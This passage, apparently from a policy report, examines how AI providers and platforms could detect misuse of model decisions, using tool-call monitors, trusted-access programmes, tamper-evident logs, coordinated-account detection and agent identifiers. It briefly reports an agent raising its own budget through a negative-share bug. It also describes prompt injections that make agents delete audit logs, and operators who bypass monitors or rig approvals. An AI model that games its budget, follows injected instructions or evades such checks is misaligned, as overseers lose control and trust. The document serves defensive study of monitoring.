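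Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that examining each interaction and immediately discarding it is not enough, because misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. Thirty days of data would contain about 60,000 of the contractor's decisions, and a monitor could see the pattern if they all came from one account. If they were spread over fifty accounts, retention would preserve the evidence but would not show that the accounts belonged to the same user.

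Many businesses objected, especially in regulated industries, where some have strict rules on who may see privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports or confidential financial information. On 19 August, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep zero data retention available and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described this as a retreat after pressure from customers. The retreat was only partial, since 30-day retention was still the default as of November, though eligible customers could temporarily use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications.

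Both new systems use software to look for patterns across interactions without requiring the provider's staff to read them. They differ in who learns about a problem:

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data can stay | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys | In the customer's own cloud storage |
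| What the customer receives | Full alerts | Flags to review |
| What the provider's staff receive | The category and severity of the alert | No human review by Anthropic is required |

The difference would matter a lot in the persona example, where the customer is the abuser. If a flag went only to the contractor, the contractor would learn that someone had noticed. OpenAI would at least receive an alert it could act on. Anthropic's arrangement suits a bank whose employee misuses Claude or whose key has been stolen, and large companies of that kind helped design it. Anthropic says its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to customers with zero data retention, so the contractor would still face some monitoring.

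Neither announcement explains whether the software can compare data held by different customers. If it can't, a contractor that appeared as fifty customers would be treated as fifty separate cases. If it can, customers may worry that the provider's software is reading their confidential records, even if no employee does.

### Trusted access for sensitive capabilities

Providers now offer some capabilities only to customers they have checked. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Google's equivalent, the Fairwind Program, has more than 650 partners, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets the conditions for membership. Anthropic restricts its Mythos models to approved partners.

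| Programme | Who can join | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over, and organisations | Individuals need an identity check, a paid plan and a physical security key |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Stronger verification, and separate approval for the most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber |
| Fairwind | Organisations that pass a background check | Internal security teams only, with tracking of each employee's access and use |
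| Mythos models | Approved partners | At least 30 days of data retention by default |

OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to resell access, pass it on through a proxy or build it into a product for others. Google also bans sharing and resale. These rules matter as much as the background checks because they tie requests to a known organisation. They bring the provider closer to the favourable case in Sun and colleagues' analysis, where legitimate users of a capability form stable, recognisable groups. OpenAI also monitors use more closely at the highest level. A project that uses GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing, and OpenAI accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list.

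Trusted access would not help detect the mayor's contractor, because choosing what to like is not a restricted capability. A provider could ask anyone who runs dozens of social media personas to prove they have clients, but a rule that covered all scheduling and ranking would also require a background check on the garden shop. Trusted access programmes make more sense for decisions made during a computer intrusion, such as which machine to attack next, because fewer people have a legitimate need for that help and most of them can show authorisation.

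Independent researchers and small firms have the most reason to object. Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red, and Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. A member who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may permanently lose the account. OpenAI also had to remove some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue because of a fault in its verification process, and asked them to apply again.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse. A stolen credential from a trusted member could be more useful to an attacker than an ordinary API key, because the model refuses fewer of that member's requests. Under the programme's terms, a customer must cover OpenAI's liability to third parties when someone uses the customer's approved credentials in breach of the terms, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply.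 Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt.

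## Monitoring tool calls

When an agent acts through tools, each of its choices becomes a tool call, which names a function and supplies its arguments. A provider needs a classifier to interpret prose, but ordinary software can read a call named "transfer" or "scan", check its arguments against a rule and hold the call before it runs. Suppose the mayor's contractor gives the model a function named "react". The model then calls "react" with a persona, a post, the action "like" and a delay of 37 minutes, instead of writing "like, in 37 minutes". A monitor can easily count and search such records.

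Researchers and companies have built many systems that check tool calls, most of them in 2026. Nearly all of them help a company keep its own agent from doing damage. The contractor is satisfied with what the agent does, so has no reason to install such a system.

### The path of one call

For most tools, the model only writes the request and the customer's software does the rest. The table follows the contractor's call.

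| Step | What happens | Who can observe it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes the call | "React" as persona 14 to the mayor's post, with a like, in 37 minutes | The provider | The provider |
| The call reaches the contractor's software | The software reads the function name and arguments | The contractor | The contractor |
| The software runs the function | It waits 37 minutes and logs in as persona 14 | The contractor | The contractor |
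| The social network receives the like | An account likes a post | The contractor and the social network | The social network |
| The software reports back | The next request to the model includes the result "done" | The contractor and the provider | The provider, by refusing the request |

The provider can withhold the call before sending it, or refuse the next request. Between those two points, the contractor's software could change the call, ignore it or run it repeatedly without the provider knowing.

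How much the provider knows also depends on who defined the tool. Customers define most tools, but for some common operations, such as running shell commands or controlling a browser, Anthropic publishes the definition and the customer's software carries out the call. Anthropic then knows what the tool is supposed to do but doesn't control what the customer's software does. Anthropic runs only a few tools itself: web search, web page fetching, code execution and tool search.

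### Checking a call before it runs

A pre-execution check runs in the customer's software after a call arrives and before the software executes it. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes one such system in detail. In its main example, someone asks an agent to summarise customer feedback, and one comment contains a hidden instruction. The agent then issues a database command that reads the list of users and deletes the audit log.

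A developer installs Aegis by adding two lines to a program. Aegis then intercepts each tool call, pauses the agent and sends the call to a separate server, which examines it in three stages:

1. It extracts every piece of text from the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. If there is too much to extract, it treats the call as suspicious.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database attacks, access to password files and leaks of personal data. What the arguments contain counts for more than the tool's name, so a dangerous call can't pass simply because it has a harmless name.
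3. It checks the call against policies that the customer has set for its tools.

Aegis then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve. If the call is held, the agent pauses for up to five minutes.

Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis on 48 attacks, and it blocked all of them. It also flagged six of 500 benign calls, a false-positive rate of 1.2%. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was less than about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the check.

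The test is too small to show how well Aegis would work in practice. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample, a perfect result would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. They were not, because the team assembled them from documented techniques, which the 22 patterns also target. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. The false-positive rate could also vary a lot between customers. All six false flags were on legitimate database queries with an "or" condition, so an analyst whose agent writes such queries all day would see far more than 1.2% of its calls flagged.

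The contractor's call would pass all three stages. The first would extract a persona, a post and the word "like". The second would find no match, because none of the 22 patterns describes a fake citizen. The third would apply the contractor's own policies. Aegis also limits each agent to 100 requests a minute, but the contractor needs only 2,000 a day, or about 1.4 a minute.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) describes a similar tool, Prempti, which checks coding agents' tool calls on a developer's computer and can allow a call, deny it or ask the user. Prempti reads only what the agent declares, so it may record that an agent compiled and ran a program, but not what the program did. This is a serious limit for decision software, because a single call can start a program that makes thousands of choices.

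### Budgets and rules on sequences

Checking calls one at a time can miss violations of a limit on their total. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $100 on a purchase without approval and up to $250 a day. Three $90 purchases in one day are each within the first limit but together exceed the second. To detect this, the monitor has to identify which purchases belong to the same customer and keep a running total.

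*Concordat* (2026) describes software that gives each run of an agent a budget of tokens, tool calls and dollars, and stops the run when any of them reaches zero. An agent that hands work to another agent must give it part of its own budget, so the two can't use the same budget twice. An early version accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its own budget by giving another agent a negative share. The developers fixed this in the next version.

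A provider could also limit how many actions each account takes, for example to 100 social media actions per day. Like any limit on volume, this would stop the marketing agency that posts for a hundred real businesses but miss the contractor if the contractor used fifty accounts.

Other systems restrict the order of calls. *Sapien*, by Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, gives the example of the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". A simple list of permitted tools would have to include the one that sends money, so a hijacked agent could send any amount to anyone. Sapien instead requires the agent to read the list of transactions first, and then permits a payment only to someone on that list and only for the amount they sent.

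For each task, a language model writes rules for which tool calls the agent may make at each point. It works from the user's request and the tool descriptions, without access to the emails or web pages that the agent will read, so an attacker can't use those to change the rules. Ordinary software then tracks the agent's progress and rejects any call that the rules don't permit.

Tiffany and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the agent, and checked whether Sapien's rules would permit any version of the attack. Sapien ruled out 93 to 95% of attacks on one benchmark and 62 to 85% on another with longer tasks. On the second benchmark, it ruled out about twice as many attacks as a list of permitted tools did. The agents completed almost as many tasks as they did without restrictions.

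*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system whose developers take more care to establish that its rules are correct. They write the rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. One rule might let an agent change a record only after reading it, and another might allow only one change, even if the agent retries after an unclear response. The system bases its decisions on trusted records and does not accept text in a tool's output as evidence.

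Sequence rules could help a provider recognise parts of an intrusion, such as scanning a machine, trying a stolen password on it and then copying its files. But authorised security testers follow the same sequence. In the persona example, the sequence is reading a post and then choosing a reaction, and ordinary users of social networks do the same.

### Call patterns as a baseline

A company can record how its agent normally uses tools and flag runs that look different, instead of writing rules. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, presented a study of 656 runs of Claude models at its own conference. The method looked only at how many tool calls an agent made, their order and how varied they were. On well-defined tasks, every run it flagged was misbehaviour. It failed on vague tasks, perhaps because good runs of those tasks also differ widely. Datadog also found that 30% of misaligned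 runs looked normal until someone compared their outputs. This is a vendor's account of its own method, and the 100% precision on well-defined tasks may not carry over to traffic in which abuse is much rarer.

This approach should suit the contractor's work, which is well defined, and it might detect if someone hijacked the campaign. It would not detect that the campaign was deceptive from the start, because the baseline would consist of the contractor's own normal runs, and each new like for the mayor would resemble the earlier ones.

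Academic studies suggest that the number and order of tool calls are often not enough to detect misuse. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on agent sessions that included several thousand attacks. Detectors that used little more than the tools' names and the length of their responses reached an AUC of 0.64. Detectors that used the contents of the arguments and responses reached about 0.9, and the best reached 0.975.

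The first kind of detector looked much better when the same tasks appeared in both training and testing. Its AUC was then 0.90, because it could learn which tools usually went with which task.

Zavrak found that a detector caught only 21 of 57 attacks (37%) that changed just the input to a tool, such as the name of a file, but 87% of attacks that changed both the input and the output. This is especially relevant to decisions because a targeting decision often consists of a single argument, such as the server to scan or the person to look up. Replacing one name with another may have serious consequences for the people concerned but barely change the record of the call.

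In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined how detectors perform when attacks are rare. In the 11 earlier evaluations they reviewed, between 16% and 86% of the test cases were attacks or anomalies. They then tested several detectors of their own. One had a seemingly good AUC of 0.879, but if an attacker hijacked 20 of 1,000 sessions, it would raise about 203 alerts, of which only 15 would be correct.

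The same detector did worse on unfamiliar tools, with its false-positive rate rising from 19% to 66% when the team hid all the tool names it had learned. This would be a particular problem for a provider, because its customers invent their own function names. Detectors trained on one benchmark also did no better than chance on another, including a design that had been almost perfect when trained and tested on the second.

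Abbasi and colleagues had more success with AlignmentCheck, which prompts a language model to judge each action. It reached an AUC of 0.93 on the benchmark where the trained detectors had failed. Even so, if 2% of sessions were attacks, fewer than one in ten of its alerts would be correct with an open model as the judge, and about one in three with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### Logs that reveal tampering

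If a check misses an abusive action, an investigator may still find it in a log. Aegis protects its log with a hash chain. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, and changing an entry changes its hash, so editing an old entry breaks the chain.

Someone with full control of the log could change it and then recalculate the whole chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that keeps the log off the computer that runs the agent and lets the operator store the latest hash somewhere else. An auditor can then detect a complete rewrite by comparing the log with the stored hash. The system can also erase private data from old entries without breaking the chain, which helps companies that must delete customers' data.

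A hash chain cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes another protected log and states that it does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain maintained by the software that ran the agent detected none, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

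An auditor should not accept the contractor's log as proof of good behaviour, however well the contractor has protected it. The provider's record of the calls its model wrote is more useful, because the contractor can't edit it. But that record doesn't show which of those calls the contractor's software ran, and the provider may not keep it for long.

### Protecting an operator and policing one

All of these systems work only if whoever runs the agent cooperates. Yuan and colleagues say that Aegis does not defend against calls that bypass its software. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee that no forbidden action will run, but only if every action passes through the checker and the checker observes it accurately. An honest company can try to meet these conditions, but the contractor can leave the checker out.

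Sapien would not stop the campaign even if the contractor installed it. Tiffany and colleagues state that Sapien does not assess whether the user's request is harmful. Given the instruction to have a hundred personas support the mayor, it would write rules that permit this. If a hostile comment then tried to make the agent support an opponent, Sapien might block the attempt, so it could make the campaign more reliable. AlignmentCheck has the same limitation, because it checks whether an action pursues a goal the user did not set, and the contractor set the goal of making the mayor look popular.

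Human approval doesn't solve this problem if the operator appoints the approver. In Concordat, the model can request approval but can't grant it, which protects an honest company from its own agent. But the application supplies the function that approves or rejects each request, and a malicious developer could write one that always approves.

The operators in Anthropic's cases often controlled all the software around the model. Anthropic reports that publicly available frameworks for attacking computers, such as PentAGI, now reproduce much of the scaffolding that GTG-1002 used in 2025. Anyone who downloads such a framework can change it, so a built-in safety check would stop only people who didn't remove it.

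These tools are more useful when an honest operator has a dishonest user. Suppose the contractor buys an ordinary social media scheduling product. The company that sells it knows which accounts each customer has connected, and could require proof that the customer represents a real person or business before the "react" function runs. Aegis could enforce that rule. The provider can encourage operators to adopt these checks and has some reason to trust those that do, but it can't assume that an operator that says it has a check is using it.

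### What the provider can enforce

The provider has the most control over the tools it runs itself. It can refuse a web search, limit the number of searches and keep a record that the customer can't edit. These controls could help against targeting, for example if an agent searches for the home addresses of several hundred activists. But a customer can use another search service, and no tool on Anthropic's list of provider-run tools would let the contractor like a post.

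The provider also sees more when a customer uses the provider's own agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the company can follow a whole session in Claude Code but has no reliable way to group ordinary API requests into sessions. The criminal in the 2025 extortion case used Claude Code, so at least some serious misuse happens where the provider can follow the whole session.

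Claude Code's permission prompts are much less useful for policing its users. By default, the user has to approve each action, but a user committing a crime will approve its steps. Many honest users turn the prompts off too. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. These experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, which suggests they were still supervising it.

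On the API, the provider can examine the list of tools a customer declares. A list with functions for switching between personas, changing network addresses and posting comments would be more suspicious than any individual call. Checking it would also take little effort, because the list arrives before the model has done anything. A customer could disguise the functions with bland names and vague descriptions, but the model may then use them badly. The evidence would still be weak on its own, since companies that test social media software might declare a similar list.

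The provider can also score the tool calls its model writes. In the same study, Anthropic had Claude rate a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. Anthropic then grouped similar calls. One of the riskiest groups, with an average risk of 6.0 and autonomy of 8.0, involved building hidden ways to steal API keys, disguised as normal software features.

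This shows that a provider can search its tool traffic for suspicious activity at scale, but not that it can tell real abuse from a test. Anthropic could not determine whether the financial trades in its sample took place, and it believed that many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations. Claude also assigned the scores by reading each call in context, so they would have the same problems as any classifier's interpretation of a neutral-looking decision.

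A provider can also intervene while the model is writing a call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, which applies rules about order and conditions during generation so that the model produces only calls that comply. This requires control over how the model generates text, which for a commercial model normally only the provider has. The method would work best when the provider knows what the tools do. It would not help with the contractor's "react" function unless the provider had a rule that distinguished a fake citizen from a real customer.

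Simple budgets may be more useful against stolen keys. In one group of intrusions that Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters criminal collective, an attacker used a victim's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Even if the victim had installed Aegis, it would probably have detected nothing, because the thief could send requests to the provider without using the victim's software. A spending or request limit attached to the key would apply to the thief as well as the owner. Unlike the contractor, an honest owner also has a reason to set one.

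### Choices that arrive as text

A customer can avoid tool calls by asking the model to give its choice as text, as in the original persona example. The provider then sees an answer to a question, with no call to a function that could act on a social network.

Having a model return decisions for other software to carry out is also a normal way to build a commercial product. *Claude Opus 4.7 for Reddit and Twitter engagement* (Diakonov, 2026) describes software that responds to social media posts. For each Reddit comment, a new Claude session returns a decision to reply or skip as structured text, and the vendor's software does any posting. On X (formerly Twitter), one session handles all the waiting posts and controls a browser itself. Diakonov says the platforms made the two designs necessary, so the lack of tool calls for posting on Reddit is not evidence of concealment.

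On X, the provider may be able to see the model operate the browser, including the pages the software returns to the model. On Reddit, the provider would have to infer from the text that a program would carry out the decision. The text could still contain most of the same information. In the persona example, the prompt lists the allowed actions and the answer names one of them, so a monitor could extract the decision and count it as it would a tool call.

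A provider should treat structured text and tool calls alike when looking for abuse. If it applied stricter rules only to tool calls, an abuser could easily switch to text. The rules would then mainly affect honest developers, who have good reasons to use tool calls and have followed Anthropic's advice to do so.

### Risk tiers and legitimate automation

A common proposal is to sort tools into risk tiers and require more checks for the dangerous ones. Reading a calendar might need no approval, sending an email might need a log entry, and transferring money might need a person's consent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents such a policy, based on the kind of action, its value and where the instruction came from. If the agent found the instruction in a document or message, the policy forbids irreversible actions and requires review even for requests to read data.

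That is a sensible precaution against hidden instructions, but much useful automation consists of acting on incoming messages. An agent that handles refund requests has to read customers' emails and do what some of them ask. Under the policy, these actions wait for a reviewer, and a small business may have nobody to review them.

Anthropic's data allow a rough estimate of how long it would take to review irreversible tool calls across a provider's traffic. In its sample, 0.8% of tool calls appeared to take irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a reviewer would have 8,000 calls to check in every million, which would take about 133 hours at one minute each. Many of them would be order confirmations and appointment reminders.

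Most of the contractor's calls would avoid review. A like is reversible and does very little harm on its own, so any reasonable scheme would put it in the lowest tier. The harm comes from a hundred fake residents acting together, which a tier based on individual actions does not measure. Moving all social media actions into a higher tier would send the contractor's calls to review, but also those of the garden shop and every marketing agency.

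Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action, because this would slow users down without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a reason to take this position, but its data support part of the argument. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, and Anthropic regards both figures as upper limits. Approving every action becomes harder as the number of steps grows. At ten seconds each, the contractor's 2,000 daily decisions would take more than five and a half hours to approve. The contractor could hire someone to click "yes", but the garden shop would have to take the time from its own staff.

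A high tier is easier to justify for scanning other people's networks or trying passwords on them. A provider could require the same proof of authorisation for these actions as in a trusted access programme. It could also require this proof when a customer asks the model to name the next target in text, because the choice of target is just as useful to an intruder in that form.

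## Evidence from the platforms where the decisions take effect

The mayor's contractor can hide the fake citizens from the model provider, but their likes have to reach the social network. The network has records of when each account joined, where it logs in from and what else it likes. It can compare all hundred accounts with one another, however many API keys the contractor used to obtain the decisions.

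Banks and attacked organisations hold other evidence. A payment company might notice that customers of several supposedly separate dating apps are all paying one studio, even though it never sees their messages. An organisation can see someone probing its systems or logging in with an employee's password from an unfamiliar place. But each organisation sees only part of the activity. Anthropic found that the Russian-speaking group GTG-20006 had scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations, each of which could observe only the scan of its own systems.

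Unlike the provider, these services can also reverse some decisions. A social network can delete the likes, and a bank can often cancel a fraudulent payment.

### How to find accounts that act together

The standard method comes from Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. It assumes that genuine users act somewhat independently, so a surprising similarity between accounts suggests that something connects them. An investigator works through four steps:

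1. Choose a behaviour to record, such as what accounts share or when they act, and leave out accounts with too little activity to judge.
2. List which account did what, giving less weight to actions that many accounts have in common.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is, and link the most similar pairs.
4. Find clusters of linked accounts and examine them by hand.

Suppose a town has 1,000 active accounts, and for two weeks the network records the half-hour intervals in which each one likes something. Each account is active in four quiet intervals, when 10 accounts are active, and four busy ones, when 100 are. The weight of an interval is log₁₀(1,000/n), where n is the number of accounts active in it, so a quiet interval has a weight of 2 and a busy one has a weight of 1.

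Ana and Ben are two of the contractor's fake citizens, and Carla is a real resident. To compare two accounts, the network squares the weight of each interval they share, adds up the results and divides by 20, the total an account would get if compared with itself. (This is the cosine similarity of the two accounts.)

| Pair | Quiet intervals shared | Busy intervals shared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
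| Ana and Ben | 3 | 1 | (3 × 4 + 1 × 1) / 20 = 0.65 |
| Ana and Carla | 0 | 4 | (4 × 1) / 20 = 0.20 |

Both pairs share four intervals, but Ana and Ben score more than three times as high because they are active together when few other people are.

One such pair is weak evidence, because about one of the town's almost 500,000 possible pairs would share at least three quiet intervals by chance. Chance would not produce a hundred accounts that nearly all match each other this closely, but there could be an innocent explanation. For example, the mayor's real supporters might all get a notification when the mayor posts.

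Pacheco and colleagues used timing in this way to look for people who talk up a cryptocurrency and then sell it. They started with 887,239 Twitter accounts, kept those with at least eight posts, and linked the 0.5% of pairs with the most similar timing. They found several groups promoting coins, along with spammers and coordinated advertisers.

In another test by Pacheco and colleagues, the largest group on one day had 404 accounts, all posting through an app that campaigned for stricter gun control. They acknowledge that the method detects coordination but not whether it is malicious, which a person still has to decide.

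### Campaigns run with language models

*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) lists similarity, timing and duplicated content among the approaches still in use. A language model can weaken all three by rewording every post and varying when accounts act.

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how much this matters. They took real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels, mostly about geopolitics and the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, and added campaigns of 5 to 20 invented channels. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each invented channel as cover, plus one or four posts that pushed a fictional story. The table gives the AUC for telling campaign channels from real ones, where 0.5 is chance.

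| What the detector compares | Easy campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | All channels post the same text | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting times | Channels post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One a day, with a vaguer story | 0.87–0.94 |

Comparing meaning worked even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. The AUC for quiet campaigns was 0.87 to 0.94, but an analyst who examined the ten most suspicious channels would, on average, have found at most one campaign channel.

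The errors also fell unevenly across political groups. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector had to flag 16.6% of real channels. It flagged 27% of those aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones and no Israeli ones. Some groups were small, so these rates are rough. The pattern makes sense because outlets that relay the same sources resemble a campaign. A network that relied on the detector's score alone would remove a much larger share of real channels from some political communities than from others.

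A detector that compares the meaning of what accounts write doesn't work on accounts that only like posts. The network would have to compare which posts the accounts like, much as Pacheco and colleagues compared which messages accounts had retweeted. Even if the model chooses a different delay for each of the hundred fake citizens, they all still have to support the same mayor. But the mayor's real supporters would also like posts that support the mayor, and *TeleTwin* did not test likes or other reactions.

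Models may leave traces as a by-product of their decisions. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* describes a simulation in which agents that could identify their allies formed denser networks and reposted more of the same material. Only ten of the 50 agents were campaign agents, and their task was to promote a candidate and a hashtag. An operator who wanted to avoid detection could give different instructions.

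Detection could become harder if ordinary users also let models write their posts. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis had a model write for the genuine channels too, detection by comparing meaning had an AUC of only about 0.6. The simulated channels were about 40 times as similar to each other as real ones. Real users would use many different models, so the simulation probably exaggerates the problem.

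### Matching a provider's records to public posts

A provider can also start from its own logs and search online for the output. OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) describes a marketing company that had ChatGPT write short comments about Philippine politics. The company also had it write sales pitches, which mentioned five TikTok channels created for the campaign. OpenAI found the channels, which all posted the same videos with different captions. It also found dozens of accounts that replied with comments from its logs. The public posts showed that the campaign had achieved little, since no comment OpenAI identified got more than single-digit replies, likes or shares.

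In June 2026, OpenAI used the same approach to find accounts that had apparently never posted ChatGPT's text. The company started with a post on X that ChatGPT had written for a Chinese-origin campaign. Accounts from a second group, which falsely claimed that ChatGPT had exposed their data, had reposted it. Accounts from both groups had also quoted one unrelated user's post within a few hours of each other.

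OpenAI then checked every account that had quoted that post. All of them appeared to be fake. They had few or no followers and were created in late 2025, and X seems to have suspended them independently. This is much stronger evidence than the timing alone, because real people often quote the same popular post on the same day. One account had also used the same image as an earlier Chinese operation, but OpenAI considered this insufficient to connect the two.

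For a like, the provider would have to match times instead of words. If its log records that the model answered "like, in 37 minutes", the provider can work out when the like should appear. Suppose the mayor's post gets 100 likes, spread evenly over a day. Any given minute then has about a 7% chance of containing one. The chance that ten separate minutes predicted from the log would all contain a like by coincidence is less than one in a hundred billion.

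The comparison fails if the contractor's software does not follow the delays closely. With a margin of half an hour either way, at least one like would fall within it by chance about 99% of the time, so a match would be almost no evidence. The provider would also need the exact times of the likes from the social network.

### Tips and shared indicators

Anthropic exposed a network of about 70 fake news sites (GTG-54002), partly with public evidence, and traced it to a French advertising agency. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes. The operator had adjusted the tone for different regions, and many X accounts spread the links.

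The burst was not conclusive, because genuine newspapers also publish the same agency story within minutes of each other. But the sites shared a hosting deployment that Anthropic could tie to a single operator, who had registered them all within ten weeks and invented their journalists. In Claude's traffic, the operation consisted of requests for articles in a fixed format with exact length limits and a few internal links, which an ordinary web publisher might also send.

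In the Kenyan case (GTG-54004), the decisive evidence came from another provider. OpenAI told Anthropic that someone it had dealt with before was active on its platform again. Anthropic investigated and found the account whose batches of 50 posts served both politicians and retail brands. Much of the political material praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Without the tip, Anthropic might have taken longer to notice an account that mixed political and commercial posts.

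Anthropic regularly shares indicators with other companies. For the fake news sites, these included web domains, X accounts and the identifier of the shared hosting deployment. A social network can search for these without seeing anyone's prompts, so sharing them is less intrusive than sharing full conversation logs. It still carries a privacy risk, because an innocent person who is flagged by mistake can lose several accounts instead of one.

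Competition law may also limit cooperation. If rival AI companies agreed to refuse the same customers, the agreement could look like a boycott, and customers' spending is commercially sensitive. The companies are safer exchanging evidence and deciding separately whom to ban. In the Kenyan case, Anthropic investigated the account itself before removing it.

Delay matters more for some decisions than for others. In one intrusion that Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters collective, a criminal used a single stolen token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a tip the next day would have been too late. Anthropic disrupted the fake news network no earlier than December 2025, at least eleven weeks after the burst of articles, but reports that the network still had no real audience.

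Even a slow tip could help the provider detect the mayor's contractor and the fifty unconnected API keys. If the social network found the cluster of a hundred accounts and told the provider which posts they had liked and when, the provider could search its logs for matching answers. It might discover that fifty apparently separate customers were serving one campaign.

### Identifiers that travel with an agent

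A receiving service can send a tip only if it knows which provider to contact. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, its own identifier. The identifier could come with information such as the company that runs the system and any earlier incidents.

In one scenario, an agent shows its identifier to every service it uses and then starts flooding discussion forums with spam. Each forum can block the agent, but that doesn't stop it from moving to another. The forums can also report the identifier to the company running the agent. When that company receives several reports about the same instance, it investigates and can shut the instance down.

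In a second scenario, a user's agent creates several more agents, possibly at different companies, and each one makes scam phone calls. The telephone service records the agents' identifiers, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police could probably use network addresses instead, so the main benefit of the identifiers would be speed. The police might still need a warrant to see the companies' logs.

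*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting incidents, because the company running an agent often cannot see the harm it causes elsewhere. Such reports could be especially valuable for agents that people run on their own computers, which no provider monitors. But attackers could flood the system with false reports, so the paper suggests linking reports to verified identities.

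Identifiers create privacy risks even if they contain no names. Services could use them to follow someone's agent from site to site, as advertisers do with cookies. The provider would probably keep a database linking identifiers to customers, and a thief could steal it or a government could demand it. Incompatible systems could also harm competition, since a large company might accept its own agents' identifiers and reject its rivals'. The European Union's Digital Markets Act has encouraged some platforms to work together, but it is unclear whether similar rules could apply to agents.

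Adoption has been limited. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information about 30 prominent agents. Only seven published stable details that would let a website recognise their traffic, and six imitated a human's browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website check that they are genuine.

Some of the infrastructure for identifying agents already exists. According to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), the internet company Cloudflare recognises registered bots and supports agents that sign their requests through Web Bot Auth, which checks each signature against a registered public key. But ordinary software can also use an agent's credentials, so a valid signature does not prove that a model chose the action.

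A signature also doesn't show the purpose of an action. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents declare whom they represent and what they intend to do. The contractor could falsely declare "personal use", and the signature on that declaration would still be valid.

The contractor could also leave the identifier out, because its own software sends the like and the provider has no way to attach an identifier to it. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could limit how much an agent can do without an identifier, and require one for large payments or contact with people. A bank can enforce such a rule more easily than a social network, because it already checks its customers' identities and handles fewer actions that look trivial. A social network would first have to work out which likes came from software.
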